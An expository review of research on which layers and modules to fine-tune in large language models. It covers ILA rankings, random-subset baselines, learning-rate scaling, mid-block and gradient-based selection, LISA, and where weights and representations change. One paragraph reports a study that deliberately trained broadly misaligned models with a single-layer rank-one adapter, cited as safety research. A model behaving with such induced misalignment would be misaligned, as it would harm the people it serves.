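Training the top 30% of modules keeps every score close to that of full training. With the top 10%, MT-Bench falls by 0.29 and Vicuna by 0.26. The MT-Bench loss is substantial by the standard Shi and colleagues use in the freezing test, where they count gains of 0.10 to 0.14 as improvements, but they describe the whole range from 10 to 30% as comparable to full training. The MMLU and HellaSwag scores are weak evidence of whether a few modules are enough, because fine-tuning wasn't expected to raise them.

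It's also hard to tell how much of the benefit of alignment remains when only a small subset is trained, because this comparison has no score for the base model. Training the top 10% would recover 83% of the gain from training everything if Mistral-7B scored 3.0 on MT-Bench before fine-tuning, but 57% if it scored 4.0.

The run with Llama 2-7B's ranking is the closest to a control at this size, since it trains the same number of modules but selects them differently. For No Robots, the two models' top 75% sets have a Jaccard overlap of 0.71, compared with about 0.60 by chance, so roughly half of the modules in their bottom quarters are the same. Mistral scored 0.15 lower on MT-Bench with the borrowed ranking than with its own, and 0.37 higher on HellaSwag. The MT-Bench difference is smaller than the unexplained gap between 4.15 and 4.33. Both rankings also come from ILA and may favour the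 same types of module, so the borrowed one isn't a random baseline.

A subset of modules can do well without any ranking. In the 2024 pilot experiment on Llama 2-7B, training only the feed-forward matrices, which make up 43% of the modules, scored nearly as well on MT-Bench as training everything. It also scored 5.40 on Vicuna and 43.06 on MMLU, compared with 5.43 and 43.18 for training everything. Training only the attention matrices scored 5.21 on Vicuna and 42.03 on MMLU. However, the two subsets also differ in size, since LoRA at rank 32 trains about 38% more weights in each block's feed-forward matrices than in its attention matrices. Leaving the attention output matrices out of the attention-only run lowered the Vicuna score from 5.21 to 5.13 but raised the MT-Bench score from 3.31 to 3.35, so differences of this size may be noise.

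Shi and colleagues repeated the selective test with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights at low precision. They fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on LIMA. Training only the top 75% of modules improved all four scores compared with training all the modules, while training the top 30% lowered the Vicuna score by 0.14 and slightly raised the other three. For all modules, the top 75% and the top 30%, respectively, the scores were 5.31, 5.56 and 5.17 on Vicuna; 2.98, 3.19 and 3.01 on MT-Bench; 43.06, 43.48 and 44.01 on MMLU; and 55.47, 55.95 and 55.82 on HellaSwag. Together with the Mistral results, these scores reasonably support the claim that training 30% of the modules can be enough, but they support the claim for 10% much more weakly.

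### Memory savings and the cost of a ranking

Training fewer modules clearly saves memory. Shi and colleagues measured it with two examples per batch and at most 1,024 tokens per example:

| Training method | Memory, all modules | Memory, top 30% | Saving | Time per step, all modules | Time per step, top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 79.4 GiB | 32.7 GiB | 59% | 396 ms | 304 ms |
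| LoRA | 32.0 GiB | 27.9 GiB | 13% | 403 ms | 359 ms |
| QLoRA | 25.6 GiB | 17.5 GiB | 32% | 523 ms | 423 ms |

Freezing modules saves the most memory in full fine-tuning, where the optimiser stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight it trains. Freezing a weight removes all three. LoRA already avoids most of this memory use, so freezing modules saves less. Full fine-tuning of 30% of the modules takes about as much memory as LoRA on all of them. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026), which also restricts LoRA to selected layers, reports similar savings on four models, of 4.2 to 14.4% of peak memory and 10.0 to 29.6% of training time.

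These memory savings depend mainly on how many modules are trained and how large they are. Training a random 30% of modules, with the same sizes, would save about as much, so the savings are not evidence that the ranking picks out the modules that matter most.

Ranking the modules also adds training time, because ILA first has to train LoRA on all of them. If that stage can stop after a quarter of a normal run, ranking the modules and then training the top 30% takes about 114% of the time of one ordinary LoRA run, not counting the 11 minutes needed to learn the mask. Reusing the ranking saves time overall only from the third run, or from the fifth if the first stage needs half a run. The first stage also needs as much peak memory as ordinary LoRA, so a GPU that is too small for ordinary LoRA can't produce the ranking. ILA is therefore more useful for someone who fine-tunes the same model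 repeatedly or can reuse a published ranking.

### Random subsets and the learning rate

A rival explanation for the selective results is that training almost any subset of a pretrained model's weights is enough if the learning rate suits the subset's size. The main evidence comes from *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (Xu and Zhang, 2024). Xu and Zhang trained only a random selection of individual weights in the query and value matrices, and searched for the best learning rate for each subset size.

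On OPT-1.3b, an older open model from Meta, full fine-tuning averaged 70.16 over eleven tasks and LoRA averaged 70.81. Training a random 0.1% of the weights gave 70.88 and 0.01% gave 70.34, but 0.001% gave only 66.68. Llama 2-7B was tested on four tasks. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, full fine-tuning reached 94.7% accuracy and every random subset reached 95.4 or 95.5%, even the one with 0.001% of the weights. The best learning rate was 0.000001 for full fine-tuning and 0.05 for the smallest subset, which is 50,000 times as high.

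A toy example shows why small subsets of weights need higher learning rates. Suppose a model's output has to rise by 1, and each weight adds 1 to the output for each unit it moves. If 100 weights can move, each has to move by 0.01, but if only 10 can move, each has to move by 0.1. Adam, the usual optimiser, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. At a rate of 0.001, the 100 weights reach the target in 10 steps, while the 10 weights need 100. If training stops after 10 steps, the small subset looks inadequate, even though it would have reached the target by then at a rate of 0.01.

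A small subset of weights can be trained safely at a higher learning rate. Xu and Zhang analysed linear regression, where gradient descent is stable only below a maximum learning rate set by how sharply the loss curves. Training a random fraction p of the weights reduces that curvature to about p times its original value, so training a tenth of them allows a rate about ten times as high. Xu and Zhang saw the same reduction in curvature in real models.

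Xu and Zhang's results don't directly show that random modules would work for ILA's purpose. Training a random 0.1% of individual weights still changes every query and value matrix in the network, whereas training 10% of the modules leaves most matrices untouched. When Xu and Zhang trained whole columns of each matrix, the scores were lower and fell faster as the subset shrank. Their language tasks also didn't include open conversation, only classification and question answering with 1,000 training examples each. Shi and colleagues cite the paper and say that random masking is often inconsistent, but they don't include random subsets in their selective test.

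### Does choosing beat chance?

Later studies of random subsets disagree, and most of them choose individual weights. *SliceFine* (2025) reports strong results on language-understanding tasks from training a random 10% of each matrix in RoBERTa, an older and smaller model. But it periodically draws a new 10%, so it trains far more than a tenth of the weights over a full run. *The Quest for Winning Tickets in Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) found that random masks inside LoRA did slightly better on average than masks that kept the weights with the highest importance. The datasets it names are for image tasks, and it still used an importance measure to set how many weights each layer could train.

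Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, extended the idea to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They trained small Qwen2.5 models with 20 different random masks, each covering 1% of the weights, at 100 times the learning rate of full training. Nearly all the masks matched or beat full training, although any two shared almost no weights. Training only the first or last layer with the same budget did worse, which fits Xu and Zhang's finding that training scattered weights works better than training concentrated ones.

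*GEM* (2025) argues that choosing weights at random is fundamentally limited because it ignores their importance. Training 0.1% of OPT-125m's weights gave 85.34% accuracy on SST-2 when they were spread evenly over the layers, and 89.53% with GEM's allocation. Xu and Zhang had reached 87.3% on the same model and task by training a random 0.1% of the weights. The training set-ups may differ, but the comparison suggests that the measured benefit of choosing weights by importance depends partly on how well each group trains its baseline.

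Two studies choose whole layers, which is closer to what ILA does. Random choice was a strong baseline in both, but they disagree on whether a selection method can beat it. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) trained LoRA on 8 of the 36 blocks of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for a scheduling task. Accuracy was 39.8% (±3.5) with blocks chosen by measuring the model's activations and 40.7% (±2.6) with random blocks. The paper concludes that placement didn't matter in this setting, but might for larger models, higher ranks or harder tasks. In *Where to Adapt Matters*, LoRA on randomly chosen layers preserved the model's existing abilities better than LoRA on every layer, but choosing layers by the similarity of their representations gave better averages than random choice on all four models.

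The outcome also depends on the measure of success. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) compared masks by how much of its earlier training the model forgot. At budgets of 5, 10, 20 and 30%, choosing weights by their gradients led to more forgetting than choosing them at random. At 30%, the scores were 0.467 for gradient-based selection and 0.361 for random selection. Each comparison used a single seed, and forgetting less doesn't mean learning the new task better.

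### How the learning rate affects ILA's tests

In *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) measured how the best learning rate depends on k, the number of blocks trained. When they trained the original weights and stored them at 32-bit precision, the best rate was roughly proportional to 1/k. With 16-bit storage, it was roughly proportional to 1/√k, because rounding cancels many small updates. With LoRA, it was also close to proportional to 1/√k, but they tested LoRA only on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

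For ILA, Shi and colleagues tuned the learning rate for training all the modules and then reused it for the subsets. For Mistral-7B on No Robots, that rate was 0.0002. If the square-root rule also holds for scattered modules, the best rate would be about 0.00023 for the top 75%, 0.00037 for the top 30%, 0.00045 for the top 20% and 0.00063 for the top 10%. The reused rate would then be slightly too low in the freezing test, which trains the top 75%, and about a third of the best rate at 10%.

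Some of the drop from 4.75 with the top 30% of modules to 4.39 with the top 10% may come from a learning rate that was too low. ILA's top 10% might do better with a higher one, in which case Shi and colleagues have understated their result. But random subsets might improve just as much, which would make the ranking unnecessary.

Chen, Villar and Hayou also give evidence that tuning the learning rate doesn't make all subsets equally good, at least as measured by training loss, contrary to the strongest form of the rival explanation. In Mistral-7B, they trained the first k blocks, the last k blocks or one of ten random sets of k blocks on code. For each k, all three placements had roughly the same best learning rate but ended at substantially different training losses. Random sets generally had the lowest loss and the last blocks the highest. The random sets also differed from one another,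 especially when k was small, and those spread more evenly through the network tended to do better. The study didn't compare the random sets with an importance ranking, so it leaves open whether ILA's choice would do better than an evenly spread random one.

The shared best learning rate also makes the freezing test more credible. ILA and the random selections froze the same number of modules, so using one rate for both probably favoured neither. The test's main weakness is still that it used only two random sets.

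### What a control would need

A proper control for the selective test would train random subsets of modules, the same size as ILA's (10, 20 and 30%), and tune the learning rate separately for each. The ILA subsets and the run on all modules would need the same amount of tuning. Researchers should choose the rates on separate validation prompts, because picking the best of five rates on MT-Bench would inflate every score.

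The random sets should have the same number of modules as ILA's set and a similar number of trained weights. In Mistral-7B at rank 32, a feed-forward matrix has 3.6 times as many LoRA weights as a key or value matrix. A set chosen by a ranking that favours feed-forward matrices would so have more trained weights than a random set with the same number of modules. Drawing the random sets with the same mix of module types as ILA's would remove this advantage. Some of the random sets should also be spread evenly over the blocks, because evenly spread sets did best in the experiments on Mistral-7B.

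With 19 random subsets for comparison at each size, the top-ranked subset would score best only one time in 20 if the ranking were no better than chance. Testing five learning rates for each of the 20 subsets at all three sizes would take 300 training runs. If subsets of equal size share a best rate, researchers could tune on three subsets per size and reuse the result for the other 17, cutting the total to 96. They would also need to repeat some runs with new seeds to check whether a difference like the one between 4.15 and 4.33 is ordinary variation.

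A first step that takes less compute would be to train only the lowest-ranked 30% of the modules, with a learning rate tuned for them. If the resulting model also scored about 4.7 on MT-Bench, the ranking would hardly matter for choosing which modules to train. If it scored far lower than models trained on random sets of modules of the same size, that would be good evidence that ILA ranks useful modules above less useful ones.

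## Choosing layers by depth or gradient size

ILA can rank modules only after training LoRA on all of them. Choosing by depth or gradient size takes less computation. A depth rule needs no measurement, and a gradient rule needs only the gradients from a few examples, computed before training starts. Most studies use these rules to pick whole blocks, then test the choice by training only those blocks.

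### Training the middle blocks

Zhao and colleagues presented Mid-Block Efficient Tuning, a method for choosing layers by depth, at the ACL conference in July 2026. They divide a model's blocks into five equal segments, add LoRA to some segments and freeze the rest. A five-digit code shows which segments have LoRA. 11111 means ordinary LoRA on every block, 01110 means LoRA on the middle three segments, and 00001 means LoRA on only the last.

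The best-known result is for OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model solved 37.5% of GSM8K problems with LoRA in only the second segment (01000), but 28% with LoRA in every block. LoRA also worked better in the middle segments than at the ends for other model sizes, though the best pattern varied.

If Zhao and colleagues used all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set, the 9.5-point gap is about five times its standard error of 1.8 points, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain it. But they report no repeat runs with new seeds, and 01000 was the best of several patterns they tried, which biases the comparison somewhat in its favour.

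Depth may not explain the whole gap either, because the number of trained weights may also have differed. For modules of a given size, the number of LoRA weights is proportional to the rank times the number of modules, so LoRA on one segment needs five times the rank to match LoRA on all five. The paper says the budget was nearly constant and lists ranks of 8 and 64. One segment at rank 64 has 1.6 times as many trained weights as five segments at rank 8. At equal rank, it has a fifth as many. The paper also credits the method with using fewer trainable parameters, which is hard to reconcile with a constant budget.

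The learning rate could also matter, because the best rate falls as more blocks are trained. A rate that suits one segment may be too high for all five, and Zhao and colleagues don't report the rates they used. Comparisons between single segments are fairer because the segments are the same size and probably suit similar rates.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that "effective alignment is architecturally localized rather than distributed", but they mainly measure performance on a maths test. They discuss the GSM8K scores only relative to full LoRA, which doesn't show how much either run improved on the untuned model.

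### How wide the middle is

Mid-Block tuning recommends training the blocks between 20% and 80% of relative depth. This range covers 60% of the network, or about 19 blocks in a 32-block model, so the rule mostly serves to exclude the first and last fifths.

Zhao and colleagues tested narrower and wider segments on OLMo2-13B, using ToxiGen. With three segments, accuracy was 46.5% for the first, 47.2% for the middle and 45.5% for the last. With ten, the differences were larger:

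| Relative depth of the trained segment | ToxiGen accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0–10% | 45.0% |
| 10–20% | 45.9% |
| 20–30% | 46.9% |
| 30–40% | 47.6% |
| 40–50% | 47.7% |
| 50–60% | 47.5% |
| 60–70% | 45.0% |
| 70–80% | 42.2% |
| 80–90% | 39.7% |
| 90–100% | 38.2% |

Zhao and colleagues describe the range from 20 to 80% of the network's depth as a broad, stable region, but their figures support a narrower one, from about 20 to 60%. Training the blocks at 60–70% did no better than training the first tenth of the network, and training those at 70–80% did worse.

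With 1,000 test items, each score would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. The differences among the first seven segments could therefore be noise, but the fall to 38.2% is too large to be. The clearest lesson is to avoid training only the last blocks. Even this lesson comes from a test on which the model did badly. If the task was to label statements as toxic or not, as is usual for ToxiGen, every score is below the 50% expected from guessing.

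The paper is also inconsistent about which end of the network is the top. Its main text calls 10000 the bottom segment and 00001 the top one, next to the output, while an appendix calls 10000 the top and 00001 the tail. Both passages place 00001 at the output, so the best segment for OLMo2-7B, 01000, was probably at 20 to 40% of depth, in the half nearer the input. Because the text calls this segment "upper-middle", a reader might instead train the blocks at 60 to 80%, where the ToxiGen scores were already falling.

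In the same appendix, Zhao and colleagues test whether the model keeps what it learned in pretraining by measuring perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a text lower probability. On MT-Bench text, the untuned OLMo2-13B had a perplexity of 13.58. Training only segments three and four raised it to 13.60, and training every segment raised it to 13.76. They take this as evidence that training the middle blocks teaches the model new material without overwriting the old. But the differences are small, and a run that changes the model less will leave it closer to the original whether or not it has learned the task.

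### Choosing blocks by gradient norm

A fixed depth range treats every model alike, whereas gradients can point to different blocks in different models. Liu and Litman (2025), in *Efficient Layer-wise LLM Fine-tuning for Revision Intention Prediction*, used them to train models that identify why a writer changed a sentence, for example to make it clearer or to add evidence. They score each block i by the norm of its gradient:

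a_i = √(Σ g_w²),

where the sum runs over the gradients of all the block's weights. A block with two weights whose gradients are 3 and −4 has a score of 5. A larger norm means that a small change to the block can lower the loss more.

Their program trains every block whose score is above a threshold γ and freezes the others. It chooses the γ that minimises

Var(scores above γ) + Var(scores at or below γ).

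If five blocks have scores of 10, 9, 3, 2 and 1, splitting them after the 9 gives variances of 0.25 and 0.67, which total 0.92. Every other split gives a total above 9, so the program trains the first two blocks. It repeats the calculation at every training step by default, so a block can move in and out of the trained set.

This rule produces an important group even when the scores have no natural gap. Scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 have a variance of 2, and splitting them after the 4 gives two groups whose variances also add up to 0.92. A high-scoring group is therefore not evidence that a model has two distinct kinds of block.

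In a second paper, *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation*, Liu and Litman (2026) also trained models to write the revisions. They first train a model to identify intentions and count how often the program selects each block. They then apply the same threshold rule to these counts to choose the blocks for the writing task. The two papers give these examples of blocks with high or active gradients:

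| Paper and model | Task | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Mistral-7B | Identifying intentions | Nearly all |
| 2025, DeepSeek-R1-8B | Identifying intentions | 3, 7, 9, several in the middle, 29–31 |
| 2026, Mistral-7B | Identifying intentions | 2, 17–22, 29–32 |
| 2026, Mistral-7B | Writing revisions | 1–20, 31–32 |
| 2026, Llama 3.1-8B | Both | 2–13, 16, 17, 31, 32 |
| 2026, Qwen2.5-14B | Writing revisions | 5–31 |

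The 2025 paper numbers blocks from 0 and the 2026 paper from 1. In the 2025 paper, DeepSeek-R1-8B had almost the same pattern at both ends as Llama 3.1-8B, probably because it is built on a Llama model. In the Mistral and Llama models, the high-scoring blocks include some of the last few, which Mid-Block tuning freezes. Mistral's pattern also changed between tasks and between the two papers, which used different datasets.

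Liu and Litman report that between 50 and 83% of the blocks selected for the writing task were also selected for the identification task. Like ILA's overlaps, this range should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If 20 of 32 blocks were selected for the identification task, a random set of blocks for the writing task would have 62.5% of its blocks in common with them on average. The method also uses counts from the identification task to choose the writing blocks, which itself creates some overlap.

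The results don't show that choosing layers by gradient norm works better than training all of them. In the 2025 results, gradient selection scored 0.4 to 3.3 points below all-layer LoRA on F1, a measure of classification accuracy, in all six combinations of model and dataset. In the 2026 results, which come from single runs, selecting blocks by gradient norm without transferring anything from the identification task beat all-layer LoRA on the average score in four of nine cases. With the transfer, it won in six of nine, but that version also had extra training on a related task.

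Gradient norm was also not clearly the best score for choosing blocks. On Llama 3.1-8B, the 2025 paper compared it with the size of each block's weights and the similarity between the vectors entering and leaving each block. Similarity gave the highest F1 on student essays (52.4, compared with 50.2 for gradient norm), and weight size gave the highest F1 on article edits (52.6, compared with 49.2 for gradient norm). Gradient norm did best on article edits when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve.

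### Why a large gradient can mislead

A block's gradient can be large because its output needs a large correction or because its inputs are large. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) separate these two causes in *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. Suppose an adapter has one weight θ, its input is φ and its output needs a correction of r. The loss is ½(θφ − r)², so the gradient at θ = 0 is −rφ. With r = 2, the gradient is −2 for an input of 1 and −20 for an input of 10, but in both cases the best θ reduces the loss from 2 to 0.

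Dividing the gradient's size by the input's size gives 2 both times. For real layers, Xu and colleagues use the approximation

score = (average gradient norm) / √(average squared size of the input features).

They find that this score adds information beyond the raw gradient norm but isn't enough by itself. Early layers often score highly yet are hard to train, because their inputs vary little in some directions. Learning a correction along those directions takes large weight changes and makes the result sensitive to noise.

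The benefits of training two layers may also overlap. Xu and colleagues show mathematically that the layers' contributions approximately add up when the layers interact weakly. They therefore recommend spreading the trained layers evenly through the network. This fits the earlier result on Mistral-7B, where evenly spread random sets of blocks tended to reach lower training losses.

Depth also affects how much computation training takes. The backward pass, which computes gradients, starts at the output and can stop at the earliest trained layer, so a late layer takes less computation to train than an early one of the same size. On Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues trained adapters in 5 of 35 layers. Training was 55 to 75% faster and performance was 9 to 17% lower, which they describe as close to the performance of all-layer LoRA. They conclude that the best placement depends on how much performance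 matters compared with speed and memory.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, come to a more specific recommendation. They estimate how much gradient a LoRA adapter would receive at the start of training, when B is zero and only B can receive any. For a module with input width d, rank r and LoRA scaling s, their estimate is

(s²·r / 3d) × (average squared gradient norm of the module's original weights).

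With r and s fixed, a module scores highly if its gradients are large for the width of its input. One W_down matrix stood out in each model tested, at layer 6 in Qwen3-8B and layer 1 in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, counting from 0. On one instruction dataset, the Qwen matrix had 14.7 to 18.2% of the total score across 252 modules, whereas an even share would be 0.4%.

They then trained LoRA in that matrix alone. On general instruction data, the Llama model averaged 61.8 over six tests, compared with 58.2 for LoRA throughout the network. Both averages are over three seeds. The single adapter had 0.7% as many trained weights. Both selected matrices lie in the first 20% of the network, which Mid-Block tuning freezes.

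The studies may disagree partly because they start from different models. Zhao and colleagues trained base models, whereas Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct had already been trained to follow instructions. An adapter for such a model can do well just by leaving most of the model's existing abilities intact. Zhang and colleagues also trace the high gradient scores partly to inputs concentrated in a few channels. Dividing by the input's measured size would account for this, but dividing by its width doesn't, so the score may overstate how much the matrix can correct.

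The same matrix ranked first before training and at every later checkpoint, on chat, maths and code data. This is consistent with the idea that ILA's rankings agree across datasets because they mostly reflect the pretrained weights.

*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) finds instead that the important layers depend heavily on the task. It selects layers by zeroing them out in the frozen base model. Training 30% of the layers, chosen separately for each task, beat LoRA on all 11 reasoning tasks. Both papers find that feed-forward modules and early layers matter most. Their results about tasks may differ because a gradient estimates the effect of a small change, while zeroing removes a layer's contribution entirely.

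### Random blocks and single adapters

An older method counts against the idea that fine-tuning needs one fixed set of blocks. Pan, Liu and colleagues, in *LISA* (2024), always train the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output matrix. They freeze all the blocks except a few chosen at random, and draw a new set at regular intervals. The trained blocks get full updates instead of LoRA. With two blocks active at a time, LISA gave these MT-Bench scores after training on Alpaca-GPT4:

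| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 1.25 | 1.90 | 2.21 | 2.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.32 | 4.41 | 4.64 | 4.85 |
| Llama 2-7B | 3.29 | 4.45 | 4.75 | 4.94 |

Three random sequences of blocks gave Llama 2-7B scores of 4.89, 4.92 and 4.94, so the order of the draws hardly mattered. But LISA trains many blocks over a run. In a 32-block model, drawing two blocks 24 times selects about 25 different blocks on average. If a few blocks were essential, most runs would train at least some of them.

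In a stricter test, Pan and colleagues trained the same randomly chosen blocks for the whole run. On Llama 2-7B, two fixed blocks scored 4.64 and eight scored 4.73, compared with 4.91 and 5.11 when the program drew new blocks about 25 times. Changing the blocks helped, but a fixed random pair still gave 92% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Such a pair has only about a 6% chance of including any particular block, so this result is better evidence than the main LISA result that no specific set of blocks is essential.

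But the embedding and output matrices may account for much of the gain. When Pan and colleagues trained only those two, TinyLlama scored 2.18, almost as high as with full fine-tuning, and Mistral-7B scored 4.51. The runs varied considerably, with margins of 0.31 and 0.27. LISA's results therefore show that good conversation scores don't require a fixed choice of middle blocks, but not that the middle blocks produce most of the gain. LISA's advantage over LoRA could also come from updating full weight matrices.

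The 2025 text-revision study used LISA's random selection but applied LoRA to the four selected blocks. On student essays, F1 was 31 to 37, compared with 47 to 50 for gradient selection. Random selection can apparently work poorly when data are scarce and updates are small, though gradient selection could also train more than four blocks.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues deliberately created misaligned models to study how misalignment arises. A rank-one LoRA adapter in a single layer was enough to produce broad misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour well beyond the subject of the training examples.

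A rank-one adapter always adds a multiple of the same vector. If the adapted module writes to the main vector, every later block receives the change as part of its input.

The result shows that a change at one depth can be enough, but not that changes at other depths would fail. Much of what one block adds to the main vector remains several blocks later, so an adapter in a neighbouring block might add a similar vector and have much the same effect. To show that one layer was essential, researchers would have to train equally small adapters at the other depths, tune each one, and find that none worked.

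## Where weights and representations change

Selective training shows how well a model can do when only some of its blocks can learn. Researchers can also train the whole model and measure where it changed, by comparing either its weights or its representations (the vectors that blocks pass to one another) before and after training. The two comparisons can give different answers, because a block's output changes when its input does, even if its weights stay the same.

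### Weight change and gains across 1,070 runs

In a study presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, Harada and colleagues started 1,070 training runs, of which 1,059 finished. They used 12 base models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters: four English, four Chinese and four Japanese. The ten training datasets were all in English and covered general instructions, code, maths and traditional language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. The researchers trained each model on 1,000 examples from each dataset, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The main results leave out two models because their evaluation conditions were inconsistent.

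Harada and colleagues measured how far the weights at each depth had moved from the base model. They then calculated the correlation across runs between this distance and the overall gain in accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that gains rise in a straight line with weight change, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

Weight change grows towards the output, but its correlation with gains peaks at a relative depth of 0.6, or about block 19 of 32, and is weaker near both ends. At that depth, larger changes also went with larger gains within each model, which rules out the possibility that the correlation arises only because some models both change more and improve more than others.

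Intrinsic dimension also shifted at the same depth. It is roughly the number of independent directions in which a set of vectors varies. Points along a curved wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even if the wire bends through three-dimensional space. Fine-tuning barely changed the intrinsic dimension of the training texts' vectors in the first half of the network, but raised it sharply from a depth of 0.6 onwards. Harada and colleagues conclude that updates in the middle layers give the model more room to represent the task. But the increase continues to the output, so it is better evidence of where the effect begins than of where it is concentrated.

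The weight changes in different models were also most similar in the middle layers, which Harada and colleagues take as a sign that the models share a mechanism for following instructions. Since the models don't share weights, the study presumably compares how much each dataset changed each model. A dataset with unusual responses could change the middle layers of every model a great deal even if the models hadn't learned the same mechanism.

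### Why the correlation doesn't show a cause

A correlation across runs identifies changes that differ between good and bad runs, so it can miss a change that is necessary in every run. Suppose that in three runs the middle layers change by 1, 2 and 3 units, the last layers change by 10, 11 and 10, and the scores rise by 2, 4 and 6 points. The correlation with gains is 1 for the middle layers and 0 for the last ones. The last layers may still be essential, because undoing their changes might remove the gain in all three runs. This is plausible here because every run used the same question-and-answer template, which every model had to learn regardless of the dataset.

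The dataset could also separately affect how far the middle layers move and how much the model improves. Harada and colleagues found that models improved more on data to which the base model gave a high probability before fine-tuning. If that probability also affects how far the middle layers move, their movement will correlate with gains even without causing them.

If the correlation pools full fine-tuning and LoRA, part of it may also reflect differences between the two methods. Full fine-tuning used a learning rate five times as high as LoRA's. Its batch size was a quarter of LoRA's, so ten passes over 1,000 examples took about 310 steps, compared with about 80 for LoRA.

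The exact position of the peak is also uncertain. With one run on each of ten datasets, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to 0.86. Pooling ten models narrows the interval, but the runs aren't independent because they share datasets and some of the models are related. So a peak at 0.6 is hard to distinguish from one at 0.5 or 0.7.

A causal test would keep the dataset and method fixed and vary how much the middle layers can change, for example by giving them their own learning rate. The experiment that showed gains from training only middle segments is closer to this, although it mostly tested maths performance.

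### Four measures of change

Zhao and colleagues measured weight change in each block as

ΔW = √(Σ ‖W_s − W_b‖_F²),

where W_b is a weight matrix in the base model, W_s is the same matrix after fine-tuning, and the sum runs over the block's four attention matrices. The Frobenius norm, ‖·‖_F, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. ΔW leaves out the feed-forward matrices, which hold about two thirds of the weights in a block like Llama 2-7B's.

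The other three measures compare how the two models represent the same texts. At each block, Zhao and colleagues average each text's token vectors into one vector. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between a text's vectors in the two models, averaged over all texts. Mean shift is the distance between the two models' average vectors.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relationships among texts. For each model, the calculation subtracts the average vector from every text's vector, then takes the dot product of every pair. This gives a table K of similarities. CKA then compares the two tables:

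CKA = Σ K_b·K_s / √(Σ K_b² · Σ K_s²),

where each sum runs over all entries. It is 1 when the tables are proportional, meaning that both models arrange the texts in the same pattern.

A small example shows how the measures differ. Take four texts with base-model vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1):

| Change to all four vectors | Cosine similarity | Mean shift | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 90 degrees | 0 | 0 | 1 |
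| Add (2, 0) | 0.22 | 2 | 1 |
| Halve the second number | 1 | 0 | 0.86 |

Each of these changes goes undetected by at least one measure. CKA doesn't detect a rotation because rotating the texts' vectors preserves the distances between them. Cosine similarity doesn't detect the last change because no vector changes direction.

### Sharp changes near the output

Zhao and colleagues applied the three representation measures to the official base and SFT versions of OLMo2. In the 32-billion-parameter model, CKA stays above 0.98 up to block 56 of 64, then falls to about 0.94 at the last block. In a 40-block model, apparently OLMo2-13B, the mean shift stays below 1 for most of the first 35 blocks and exceeds 12 by the end. Both changes begin about 88% of the way through the model.

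Even at the last block, CKA is 0.94, so most of the original pattern remains. The jump in mean shift may also look larger than it is, because mean shift is an absolute distance and the same relative change produces a larger shift where the vectors are longer. In the last fifth of the network, the representations grow sharply in scale and collapse into fewer directions in both the base and fine-tuned models, so these changes are mostly a property of the pretrained network.

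To measure weight change (ΔW), Zhao and colleagues did their own fine-tuning on another dataset. In OLMo2-13B, ΔW was about 0.05 in the early blocks, rose steadily after the midpoint and exceeded 0.10 in the last block. This increase was gradual compared with the late jump in mean shift.

Blocks whose weights changed more tended to have less similar representations (the correlation between weight change and cosine similarity was −0.79). But the weight changes and representation changes come from different training runs. Any two quantities that grow with depth will also correlate across blocks, even if neither causes the other.

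Zhao and colleagues also tried to predict the next token directly from each block's output. For OLMo2-32B on MMLU, accuracy was below 5% over the first 50 blocks, then climbed above 60% in the last 14. They link this rise to the model's adaptation to the task. But every language model has to turn its vectors into a prediction by the last block, so the base model might well show a similar rise.

One proposed explanation for the larger weight changes near the output is that the training signal is strongest there and weakens as it travels back through the network. If so, the last blocks may change more because of their position rather than because the task depends on them.

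### Equalising the updates

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tested this possibility by forcing every block to change at the same relative rate. The study covers 240 runs on 15 models, most with fewer than 400 million parameters.

Billa used Procrustes distance to measure how much each model's representations of 290 fixed inputs changed at seven depths. This measure centres the two sets of vectors, scales each to a total size of 1, rotates one to match the other as closely as possible, and takes the remaining distance. A distance of 0 means the sets are identical apart from rotation, and about 1.41 means they are essentially unrelated. A slope of 0.2 means that a straight line fitted to the seven distances rises by 0.2 from input to output.

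Without the control, 189 of 190 runs had a positive slope, including runs with LoRA, with the lower half of the blocks frozen, and with the same learning rate at every depth. The exception was a run on a code model, with a slope of −0.03. The change was more concentrated in some models than in others. As measured by CKA, the last of the seven depths accounted for almost all of the change in OPT-125m but 47% in Pythia-160m.

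In the control, Billa lets the AdamW optimiser propose an update for each block, then rescales it:

new update = proposed update × 0.001 × (size of the block's weights / size of the proposed update).

Suppose one block has weights of size 100 and a proposed update of size 0.2, while another has weights of size 50 and a proposed update of size 0.01. Rescaling changes the update sizes to 0.1 and 0.05 without changing their directions, so each block's weights move by 0.1% of their size.

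AdamW already evens out some differences in gradient size, but blocks can still differ in relative update because some have larger weights or less consistent gradients. The control removes the differences in relative update, whatever their source.

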